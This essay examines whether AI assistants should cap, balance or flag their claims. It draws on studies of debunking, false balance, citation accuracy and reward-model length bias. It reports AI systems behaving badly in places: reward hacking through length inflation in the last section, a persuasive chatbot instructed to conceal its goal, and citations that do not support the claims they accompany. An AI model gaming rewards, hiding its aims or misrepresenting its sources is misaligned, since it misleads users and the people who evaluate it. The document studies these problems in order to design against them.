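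| Strongest-first rule | "No," the best evidence, and an offer of more | The best arguments, with others on offer | Every study, since the user has asked for them all | The main points, with others on offer | The main points for each side, with others on offer |
| Matching rule | As many claims for a link as against it | An op-ed that argues against itself | Equal numbers of favorable and unfavorable studies | Equal numbers of claims for each drug | Equal numbers for each side |
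| Arguing-only cap | Depends on whether correcting a myth is arguing | Five claims, although the user asked for an argument | Every study | Five claims if the assistant recommends a drug | No limit |

### When officials dispute settled science

Scientists have answered the question of whether vaccines cause autism. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Vaccines don’t cause autism. Here’s how we know* (2026) cites decades of strong research showing that they don't. But in November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to suggest that they might, as Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reported. By August 2026 President Trump had ordered changes to childhood vaccination and publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism. His health secretary's own research had still produced no evidence of a link, according to Seitz and Armour's *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt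 for Autism Culprits Stalls* (2026).

This makes a per-conclusion cap hard to apply. If a conclusion counts as disputed whenever prominent people dispute it, politicians can limit how much evidence an assistant gives for a settled fact just by denying it. If only disagreement among experts counts, the developer has to decide who the experts are, and can no longer simply defer to the government's health agency.

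A matching rule does worse, because giving both sides equal space suggests that they have equal evidence. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) describes an experiment in which 320 students read one of four articles. Students who read claims for and against a link were less certain that vaccines are safe and less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children. *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (Dixon and Clarke, 2013) reports a companion experiment with 327 people, in which balanced articles also made readers more likely to think experts were divided.

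The obvious fix is to give each side space in proportion to its evidence. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) call this a weight-of-evidence strategy in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, and OpenAI asks for something similar in its Model Spec. An assistant limited to three claims can't give a fringe position 5% of them, but it can say that nearly all experts reject the position. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) reports that telling readers how experts divide on a question can reduce the uncertainty that conflicting claims create.

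A single claim about scientific consensus can be persuasive by itself. Van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach found in a randomized experiment that telling people about the scientific consensus raised support for vaccines (*Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*).

Summaries also help answer another objection to caps, which is that some conclusions rest on many independent lines of evidence. Suppose ten independent studies each double the odds that a vaccine is safe. Someone who starts at even odds should reach 8 to 1 after three studies and about 1,000 to 1 after all ten, so a reader who sees only three will be much less confident than the evidence justifies. An assistant could fix this by saying, "Ten independent studies looked for a link, and none found one."

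A strict cap pushes an assistant toward broad claims that readers mostly have to take on trust. For example, a reader can easily look up a single study, but to confirm a one-claim summary of ten studies, they have to find all ten and make sure no others were left out.

### Would a cap make debunking less effective?

Ecker's experiments suggest that fear of a backfire is no reason to limit counterarguments. Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2020) likewise conclude in *The Debunking Handbook 2020* that using more counterarguments, provided they are relevant, generally reduces false beliefs more.

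AI assistants can deliver those counterarguments well. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then chat with an AI that argued against it. In two experiments, belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is unusually large for a correction. The effect had not changed substantially two months later. A cap that stopped an assistant from doing this would have a real drawback.

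Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why these conversations work by changing one feature at a time. These are some of the results from their first experiment, which used GPT-4 and had 1,290 participants:

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard conversation) | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 13.8 |
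| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the conversations without facts were clearly less effective than the standard ones. Facts therefore seem to account for most of the effect, but the AI didn't need so many of them. The brief version made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2, in less than half as many words, and was not measurably less effective. It mostly cut friendly remarks and kept the evidence.

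The experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points. The brief version could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 points less effective than the standard conversation to 6.9 points more effective. A moderate cut in claims is therefore unlikely to make an argument much less effective.

The experiment can't show how well a strict cap of three claims for the whole conclusion would work. The AI wrote three messages per conversation, and the brief version averaged about six claims in each. A limit of five per reply is close to that average, but three for the whole conclusion is far below it. Conversations in the brief version contained roughly eight specific facts about the world, such as the temperature that steel reached in a fire, and those in the version without facts contained fewer than one.

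A second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 participants, replaced the conversation with a single message written for each participant. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, though the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 101%. An assistant can apparently do most of its debunking in one reply if it knows what the person believes and why.

Facts that aren't chosen for the reader seem to persuade much less. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied people who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, some participants chatted with an AI that argued against their theory, some read a list of 15 fact-checked statements with sources, and others chatted with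 an AI about something unrelated.

Compared with the unrelated chat, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. The list of 15 true claims lowered it by only about one point in each, though the list wasn't written to persuade anyone, so this isn't a pure test of relevance. In the Trump experiment, the AI lowered belief even though almost nobody knew anything about the gunman. It often pointed out how much was still unknown and urged people to wait for evidence.

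These results support a limit that makes an assistant choose relevant claims, but not one so low that the assistant can't address the person's actual reasons. They provide less evidence about what people learn to do for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that such conversations build no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones.

### When the user asks for everything, or for one side

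A fixed cap works worst when someone asks for a lot. A researcher who wants every study on a drug and gets five has to keep asking for more or switch to another assistant. The full list may contain far more claims than the researcher can check, but they asked for material to work through, not to be persuaded.

A rule requiring the same number of claims on each side would distort the same list. If 40 trials favor the drug and 10 don't, the assistant could follow the rule only by dropping 30 favorable trials. The researcher would then conclude that the evidence was evenly split.

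A cap that applies only to arguments creates a different problem for op-eds. An op-ed is supposed to take a side, and the person who asked for it knows that, so the cap would restrict the assistant exactly when the user wants an argument. A developer could avoid this by capping the arguments the assistant makes to a user, such as its own advice, but not those it writes for a user, such as speeches, essays and letters.

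The people who read the op-ed haven't asked for it, though, and they may not be able to check its claims any better than the user could. Someone could also ask for fifty different letters and send them all to the town council, and capping the claims in each letter wouldn't help much. Newspapers already limit the length of op-eds and hold writers responsible for what they publish, so the case for an extra limit in the assistant is weak.

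### When the sixth claim matters most

A fixed cap on claims could be dangerous. If a patient asks which of two blood pressure drugs to take, an assistant keeping to the cap might leave out that one of them reacts badly with something the patient already takes. That warning could save the patient's life, and no gain in readability would justify omitting it.

A strongest-first rule can lead to the same mistake if "strongest" means "best at supporting the conclusion." An assistant that prefers the newer drug would then lead with three of its benefits. A patient should first hear the claims most likely to change the decision, whichever drug they support. This is close to the US Supreme Court's test for what companies must tell their shareholders.

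The assistant can also ask questions before it answers. If it knows which medicines the patient takes, and whether side effects such as dizziness would bother the patient more than an extra daily pill, it can leave out many claims without omitting any that matter.

Offering more on request isn't enough protection, because people have to know what to ask for and may not ask even when they would benefit. *In pursuit of informed voters* (2026) compared a voting-advice chatbot with an improved version of a conventional voting-advice tool in an experiment with 159 people during the 2024 European elections. People requested information less often from the chatbot but rated the two tools about equally, so a developer who looked only at satisfaction ratings would have missed the difference.

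A specific question, such as "Do you take any other medicines? Some of them matter here," would probably get more replies than "Would you like to know more?" The assistant should state serious risks in its first answer, whether or not the patient asks.

### Where does informing end and arguing begin?

A cap that applies only when the assistant is arguing looks like a good fit for politics, because most people who bring political questions to an assistant want practical help. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' political messages. The cap would affect some of the writing requests, but not most of these messages.

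Evidence also suggests that assistants inform people well. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). They estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice.

They then ran an experiment with 1,147 people, who rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, then rated the statements again. On the topics they had researched, people came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by almost the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users.

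In a follow-up with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to agree with whatever the user already thought. People learned about as much as they did from the ordinary version. This is reassuring, but the experiments used 2024 models and covered only four topics in one country. They show that a chatbot can leave people better informed, but they don't show that it needs many claims to do so, because they didn't compare long replies with short ones.

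Other studies point the same way. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found that Americans learned about as much about crime rates and vaccine safety from ChatGPT as from Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, gave California voters either a traditional digital guide or a chatbot that drew on the state's official voter guide. Voters with the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. This result somewhat supports giving people information as they ask for it instead of all at once.

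A cap that applies only when an assistant is arguing would be easy to avoid, because information changes opinions too. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that telling the AI to inform people reduced belief about as much as telling it to persuade them. In Luettgau's experiment, people who researched a topic shifted toward progressive views on it, whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. An assistant could therefore move opinions just as far without triggering the cap by presenting its case as background.

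A developer could instead apply the cap whenever most of a reply's claims favor one answer to a disputed question, whatever the assistant is trying to do. An evaluator could check this from the text. But the rule would again need a definition of "disputed," which raises the same difficulties as the vaccine case. It would also limit accurate answers to questions where the evidence points one way.

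### Why not limit claims per 100 words?

A limit on the claim rate would often penalize the wrong reply, as it would have in the 2026 persuasion experiments, though it might seem fairer to long answers.

In debunking, too, a limit on claims per 100 words could rule out the shorter version. The standard AI in *Just the Facts* made 26 claims, or about 2.1 per 100 words, and the brief one made 18, or about 3.0 per 100 words. A limit of 2.5 would allow the standard version and forbid the brief one, although the brief one gave people less to read and check with no measurable loss of benefit.

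Nor is a patient who can't check twenty claims about a drug any better off if the assistant spreads them over three pages.

### Three claims instead of twelve

To see what a cap does to a particular argument, suppose a resident asks whether the invented town of Millbrook should close its main street to cars. An assistant might reply with 12 claims:

> Yes, it should. Aldersey closed its own main street in 2019. Shop takings there rose by 8 percent within a year, and the number of shoppers rose by 15 percent. Cars have hit nine people on Millbrook's main street in the past five years, and two of them were children. Air pollution outside the elementary school is above the legal limit. The bus company supports the plan, and so do 31 of the street's 48 shopkeepers. During last summer's trial closure, traffic noise fell by half and fire crews reached every call on time. The parking lot behind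 the church is half empty on weekdays. The county has offered to pay 60 percent of the cost.

Under a strongest-first rule, it might give three of them:

> I think so, mainly because it would make the street safer. Cars have hit nine people there in the past five years. Fire crews reached every call on time during last summer's trial closure, and 31 of the street's 48 shopkeepers support the plan. I have nine more points in favor, on subjects such as trade, air quality and cost. There is also a serious case against it, mostly about deliveries and disabled access. I can go into more detail on any of these.

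The second reply is easier to check, because the resident could look up the accident records, call the fire department and talk to a few shopkeepers in an afternoon. The reply also makes clear that there is another side. But the cap didn't cause that improvement, since the assistant could have added the same sentence to the long version.

The short version leaves out some useful information. Without asking, a shopkeeper who cares most about takings won't learn what happened in Aldersey, nor will a parent learn about the pollution outside the school. The list of subjects helps both of them ask, but only if they read to the end and have time for a follow-up question. The short version also hides how varied the evidence is. Accident records, air measurements and another town's sales figures come from different sources, so a mistake in one wouldn't affect the others.

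The resident depends more on the assistant's choice of claims when the reply is short. Suppose seven of the nine people were hit at a junction that would stay open to cars. Leaving this out would make both replies misleading, but the short one more so, because it gives safety as the main reason. With the long reply, the resident could discount the accidents and still have ten claims to consider.

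Three claims selected to favor one side can mislead as badly as thirty. An advocate with plenty of favorable facts proves no more with 25 of them than with five, so a cap would do little to stop a dishonest assistant. A cap helps mainly when the assistant is honest and the reader is willing to check its claims, because the reader can finish checking a short list.

### What if other persuaders have no cap?

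A cap on one assistant could also help less scrupulous persuaders. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. If a campaign's chatbot makes thirty claims for a policy and a voter's assistant answers with three, the voter may side with the campaign because its case seemed better informed.

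Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the effects of persuasive AI depend on what it replaces. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so a long, accurate reply from an assistant might be better than whatever the voter would have heard otherwise. They add that this depends on accuracy, which varied widely between models, and on whether people can absorb so much information.

The objection is strongest against a cap that applies to everything the assistant writes. If a voter pastes in a campaign's thirty claims and asks which are true, the assistant should be free to check all thirty. A cap on only the assistant's own advocacy would still allow this. The debunking experiments also suggest that a reply to a long list of claims doesn't have to answer each one, as long as it addresses the reasons the person finds convincing.

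On the other hand, a few companies' assistants talk to hundreds of millions of people. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give power to the companies that build it, partly because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. If an assistant has a slight lean that nobody has noticed, limiting how hard it pushes its own conclusions would reduce the damage, though it would not correct the lean.

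### Which parts are value judgments?

Experiments can show how a cap changes what people believe, understand and check, but not how much each of those changes matters. Suppose a cap halved an assistant's influence over people who couldn't check its claims, but also left one reader in ten without a fact that would have changed their decision. Two developers who accepted these results could still disagree about the cap. One might favor it, believing that no company should have so much influence over people who can't check what it tells them, while the other might oppose it, believing that adults are entitled to every relevant truth, even one they can't check.

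Most of the choices in designing a cap have both parts:

| Choice | What evidence could show | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| How many claims to give first | How much readers understand and remember at each length | How much detail is worth losing for better understanding |
| Which conclusions count as disputed | Where experts stand, and how sure they are | Whether public disagreement should count when experts agree |
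| How much space to give the other side | Whether readers come away with an accurate view of the evidence | Whether a view with many supporters and little evidence deserves space |
| Whether to exempt op-eds and speeches | How those texts affect the people who read them | How far an assistant is responsible for what its users publish |

A strongest-first rule requires the fewest contested value judgments because it delays claims rather than withholding them. It works in all five test cases if the assistant ranks claims by how much they could change the user's decision, mentions any serious case on the other side, and never holds back a serious risk. It barely caps the number of claims, though, since anyone who wants thirty can have them.

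Developers could go further and let people choose how many claims they see first. That would suit both the patient who wants the short version and the cardiologist who wants everything. But many people never change the default, so developers would still decide how much those people see.

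## Should an assistant flag claims the reader cannot check?

Flagging lets an assistant keep claims that a cap would force it to leave out. But a flag could mean that a claim is uncertain, disputed or impractical to check, and each calls for a different response from the reader.

Suppose a patient asks about a new blood pressure drug. Here is an invented reply with one flag of each kind:

> It lowers blood pressure about as much as the older drug. About 1 person in 50 stops taking it because of dizziness **[I'm not sure of this figure]**. It also protects the kidneys better **[specialists disagree about this]**. Serious reactions were rare in the manufacturer's safety records **[the manufacturer hasn't published these, so you can't check them]**.

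The flag on dizziness is an **uncertainty flag**, which means the model gives the figure a fairly low chance of being right, so the patient should look it up. The kidney claim has a **dispute flag**, which means experts disagree about it. Looking up one source won't settle that claim, so the patient should ask what the specialists disagree about. The last is a **checking flag**, which means the patient has no practical way to confirm the claim. The claim may be true, but the patient may not want to base a decision on it.

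A vague mark such as "treat with caution" would hide whether a claim is disputed or just hard for the reader to check. A drug regulator who has seen the manufacturer's records doesn't need a flag for claims the reader can't check, but needs to know about a dispute as much as the patient does. Claim-flooding is a problem mostly because readers can't check so many claims, yet researchers have studied uncertainty much more.

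### Can readers tell which answers to trust?

Flags would be unnecessary if readers could already spot doubtful claims. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether they can, using 301 Americans and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

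On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. People were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have rated the right answer higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, would have been higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

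People were more confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than in the same answers with short ones (24 to 34 words), but the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Wording helped more. People were much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure." Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant whose wording always matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. In that subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at spotting wrong answers. But their own answers didn't improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A flag can help readers decide when to look further, but they still have to find the better answer themselves.

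The experiments probably exaggerate how much people overrate assistants. The researchers deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Today's models are much more accurate. Each answer also had only one statement of confidence, so the experiments didn't test whether people can keep track of, say, five flags among twenty claims.

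### What a missing flag implies

The main risk of flagging some claims is that readers may trust the unflagged ones more. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 12 true headlines and 12 false ones. For some participants, half the false headlines had a warning that fact-checkers disputed them.

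People who saw no warnings rated the accuracy of false headlines at 22.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw warnings on some headlines gave false headlines with a warning 18.7 and those without one 22.9. Both effects were small, with a drop of 3.3 points for headlines with a warning and a rise of 0.9 for those without.

A second experiment used a more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The participants, 1,568 people who share political content online, said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any stamps, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines had stamps, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the false ones without stamps.

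Stamps reduced sharing of the false headlines they marked by 13.7 points but increased sharing of unstamped false headlines by 6.4 points. If those effects stayed the same size however many headlines had stamps, fact-checkers would need to stamp about a third of false headlines to keep overall sharing of them from rising. The real threshold is probably lower, because people should read less into a missing stamp when stamps are rare.

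Pennycook and colleagues show that this reaction can be rational. A headline without a warning may have passed a fact-check or may never have been checked, so a reader who can't tell which should trust it slightly more than before. When the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, a missing stamp clearly meant "not checked." The effect disappeared, and people became slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines.

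The same problem could be worse for an assistant. Readers know that fact-checkers can't get to every headline, but an assistant writes every claim in its reply, so readers may assume it considered flagging each one. Suppose two of the 20 claims in a reply are wrong, and the assistant flags four claims, including only one of the wrong ones. The 16 unflagged claims then have an error rate of about 6%, compared with 10% for the whole reply, so readers have reason to trust them a little more but not to treat them as verified.

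An assistant can reduce this risk by explaining what its flags cover: "I've marked the figures I couldn't confirm. I haven't looked into whether specialists disagree." It could also mark the claims it has confirmed, as the "TRUE" stamps did. David Rand, one of the researchers, advises social media platforms to test how warnings affect everything else on the page (quoted in MIT, 2020), which is good advice for developers too.

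### Why not flag everything?

Flagging every claim would avoid the implied truth effect, but the reader couldn't use the flags to tell which claims are more likely to be wrong. In a reply with 20 claims and two errors, if the assistant flags four claims, including both errors, each flagged claim has a 50% chance of being wrong. If it flags all 20, the chance is 10%, the same as with no flags. A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" has the same weakness.

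Flags on claims the reader can't check are the most likely to spread this way, because a patient can't easily check most claims about a drug. The assistant would do better to say so once and save the flags for claims that could change the patient's decision: "You'd need medical training to check most of this. It's worth asking your pharmacist about the interaction with ibuprofen."

### Scoring each claim

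To flag uncertain claims well, an assistant needs to estimate how likely each claim is to be right. The simplest method is to ask the model for an estimate. Another is to have the model answer the same question several times and count how often each claim comes up. If "1 person in 50" appears in only one of five answers, the model is probably guessing. Repeated sampling works less well for popular misconceptions, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

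*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of scoring claims when the model has a reference text. Asking for a numerical score worked better than asking for a yes or no, and averaging several scores helped. Small models that only judge whether a text supports a claim did as well as large language models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation. The computation needed is therefore not a strong objection to scoring every claim, at least when a good reference text is available.

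The scores are still far from perfect. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that many seemingly unrelated failures of language models come from a mismatch between confidence and reality, and that developers should make fixing that mismatch a main goal of training.

Scores of this kind also don't directly measure whether experts dispute a claim or whether the reader can check it. A model can give a high score to the claim that a study found a benefit, even while specialists argue about whether the study was any good. An assistant needs evidence about what experts think to flag disputed claims, and some knowledge of the reader to flag claims the reader cannot check.

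### Removing claims until the rest are reliable

A developer could use the same scores to delete doubtful claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, describe a way to do this that controls how often a reply contains any error at all. It works like this:

1. Collect some practice questions, have the model answer them, and split each answer into claims.
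2. Have the model score each claim, and have people mark each one right or wrong.
3. For each answer, find the highest score that any wrong claim received. Keeping only claims above that cutoff would remove every error in the answer.
4. Choose one cutoff high enough to work for the desired share of answers, and apply it to new questions.

Suppose nine practice questions have cutoffs of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. To make 80% of new replies free of errors, we use the eighth cutoff, 0.70. The cutoff that a new question needs is equally likely to fall in any of ten places: below all nine, between two adjacent ones, or above them all. In eight of those ten places, it is no higher than 0.70. For a target of 90%, we would need the ninth cutoff, 0.90.

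Suppose the model writes four claims about Abraham Lincoln, including the false claim that he was born in Idaho (he was born in Kentucky). That mistake comes from Mohri and Hashimoto's illustration, but the scores are invented.

| Claim | Score | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was the 16th US president | 0.97 | Keep | Keep |
| He led the country during the Civil War | 0.94 | Keep | Keep |
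| He practiced law in Illinois | 0.85 | Keep | Remove |
| He was born in Idaho | 0.40 | Remove | Remove |

Both targets remove the error, but the stricter one also removes a true claim. The same happened when Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write short biographies. Only about a quarter were free of errors, and raising that to about 80% meant removing around half the claims. For math problems, removing only a tenth of the claims raised the error-free share by about 15 percentage points.

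This method limits claims according to their reliability rather than to a fixed number. It also tends to set a stricter cutoff for long answers, because more claims mean more chances of a confident mistake, and one such mistake is enough to require a high cutoff.

The guarantee holds on average across many questions, so any particular reply may still be wrong. An empty reply counts as free of errors, and Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often left little or nothing useful. The practice questions must also resemble the real ones. When Chen and colleagues set the cutoff using claims written by a different model, accuracy could fall below the target. It fell sharply when they added plausible false claims to the answers. A general assistant gets questions on all kinds of subjects, so its developer would struggle to find practice questions that match.

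Deleting a claim can also do more harm than leaving it in. If a model assigns a 60% probability to a dangerous interaction between two drugs, a patient taking both needs to hear about it. A developer could apply the same cutoff but flag the low-scoring claims instead of removing them. The guarantee would then cover the unflagged claims, so readers would know exactly what a missing flag means, and the patient would still see the warning.

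### Do citations make claims checkable?

A citation can let readers check a claim they otherwise couldn't. But readers may take the link as proof without opening it, so it is important to know how often the source supports the claim.

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analyzed conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and put some of their questions to newer models. In replies that used web search, the citation right after a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time. Other links in the reply and pages the assistant found but did not cite supported some of the remaining claims. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in anything the assistant found, and those claims were also less accurate.

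Invented links are now a smaller problem. They made up 1% to 2% of citations in Amani and colleagues' data, although *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the figure at 3% to 13%. More often, the page exists and covers the right subject but doesn't support the assistant's claim. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write research reports. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

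The share of cited claims that checked out also fell as the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models mix up sources when they have too many to combine. If so, an assistant that gathers more evidence for a long argument may make each piece harder to verify.

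The test was strict, however. If a passage ended with one citation, that citation counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it. A true claim could also fail because its source didn't mention it.

Quoting the source next to the claim would save readers from searching a whole page. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 medical questions this way, using official treatment guidelines. The best models gave exact quotations that fully supported 72% to 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37%.

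Most of the other quotations supported only part of the claim. For example, a quotation might confirm that doctors should prescribe a drug, but not the dose. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85%. So the guidelines usually contained the evidence, but the model had quoted too little of it. Developers can probably fix this more easily than false claims.

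Citations to research papers show a similar pattern. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three open models on unsolved questions in biomedicine. Nearly all the papers the models cited existed, but only 37% of those fully supported the claim they were cited for. Another 47% supported part of it, and 16% were the wrong paper. The AI judges rating the citations read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support later in some papers.

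These failures may occur partly because models don't choose citations by looking up where a claim came from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study in which van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

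A second model could check each citation and flag the bad ones, but it would sometimes flag good citations and miss bad ones. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models on a deliberately hard set of citations, 18% of which supported their claims. On a scale where 1 means finding every supported claim without accepting any unsupported ones, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.75, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

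### One flag for the whole conversation

Flags on individual claims can't warn readers that an assistant has chosen its claims to favor one side. A flag on the whole conversation can. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr described earlier, 1,500 British adults chatted with the same persuasive chatbot, but saw different information about it:

| What people saw | Average rise in support for the policy (points out of 100) |
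|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label saying the chatbot was AI | 13.1 |
| The AI label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no measurable difference, although 98% of people remembered it afterward. It gave them little new information, since 98% of people who saw no label also realized they were talking to an AI.

People who saw the fuller disclosure learned that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and which position it would argue for. They also saw the instructions themselves, including one not to reveal the chatbot's goal. A banner repeated the warning throughout the chat. About 15.5% of this group openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.1% of people who saw no label.

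This is strong evidence that disclosure can reduce persuasion, but it doesn't show that people's opinions became more accurate. The disclosure made people discount claims that were almost all true. They were right to do so if they would otherwise have treated one-sided evidence as balanced. But someone who discounted everything would also have ignored good reasons to change their mind.

The experiment applies most directly to an assistant that a company or campaign has told to argue for something. It is harder to apply to an ordinary assistant, which has no hidden instruction to reveal. Telling people that it is an AI would probably achieve as little as the label did, and warning them that it was trying to change their minds would be false if it wasn't.

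An assistant can still be open about how it chose its claims. When it argues for a conclusion it has reached, it can say, "These are the points that convinced me, and I've left out most of the case against." Nobody has tested whether a sentence like this makes readers more careful, and there is reason to expect a smaller effect than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found. They disclosed the aim, the method and the secrecy together, so people may have reacted mainly to the secrecy. In Costello and colleagues' debunking experiment, simply warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference.

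A disclosure that works at first may become less effective as people get used to it. An assistant that described every reply as one-sided would have this problem, as would one that flagged every claim.

### Avoiding statements that mislead

An assistant could also try to write claims that need fewer flags. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a "pedantic mode," in which an assistant avoids statements that are even ambiguously misleading. To test it, an evaluator would list every claim a careful reader could reasonably think the assistant was making and check each against sources. The assistant would lose points for any statement that someone could read as false.

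The invented argument for closing Millbrook's main street implied that a similar closure had raised shop takings in Aldersey. In pedantic mode, the assistant might tell the reader that the cause is in doubt by writing, "Shop takings in Aldersey rose by 8 percent in the year after the closure, but I don't know whether the closure was the reason."

Pedantic replies would be longer and sometimes tedious, so the mode suits medical or financial decisions better than everyday questions. It could also encourage assistants to hedge until they say almost nothing. Forethought tries to prevent this with a separate clarity test, which would penalize hedging that hides what the assistant is committed to.

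The bigger weakness is that the mode covers only individual statements, so a one-sided list of carefully worded reasons would pass. But an evaluator could also check what the reply as a whole implies. If a careful reader would conclude from it that there was no serious case against the closure, that implication would count as a false claim too.

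## How could such a norm be trained and tested?

Training an assistant to make fewer claims works against some of its existing training, because people and other models often give higher ratings to replies that contain more information.

### What pushes the number of claims up?

Some of the best evidence about human raters comes from websites where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes on models that search the web. Longer answers tended to win, and an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar one would get about 58% of the votes. People also preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped almost as much as citations that supported the claim. The preference for length was less than half as strong when people only wanted to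 look up a fact.

Experts seem less swayed by length. In *SciArena* (2025), where researchers voted on answers to scientific questions, the longer answer would get only about 54% of the votes. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of these votes, controlling for the models that wrote the answers, the sources they cited, and how much content each answer had that the other lacked. Length then made no clear difference, but answers with more unique content still won more often. Researchers may have preferred longer answers because they contained more, which still gives an assistant a reason to add claims.

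Developers often use a language model as the judge because it is cheaper than paying people. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare ordinary answers with altered ones. Answers that repeated the same text three times lost more often than they won. Asking for more detail made answers win more often, and asking for brevity made them lose. A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%. So the judge was mostly rewarding information rather than length. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) adds that model judges favor specifics such as numbers and cited authorities, and can overlook whether they are correct.

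Some newer judges also favor longer answers. Of the four open models that Hou and colleagues tested, Gemma and Qwen did so strongly, while Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge, hardly did. Adding an instruction to counter length bias changed at most 3% of any judge's verdicts.

Reward models differ in whether they favor wordy or concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school math problems by pairing a right answer with a wrong one. An older model picked the right answer 84% of the time when that answer was the wordy one and 50% of the time when it was the concise one. The other four did better when the right answer was concise, and one scored 81% on concise right answers and 56% on wordy ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model favors wordy answers and needs correcting for it.

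When a reward model favors length, training can exaggerate the preference. Reward hacking means earning a higher score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting style, especially length, its most common form. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training an open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward model doubled the average length of its answers on one benchmark, from 1,171 tokens (words or parts of words) to 2,343. With a rescaled reward, its answers averaged only 1,178 tokens, and its benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

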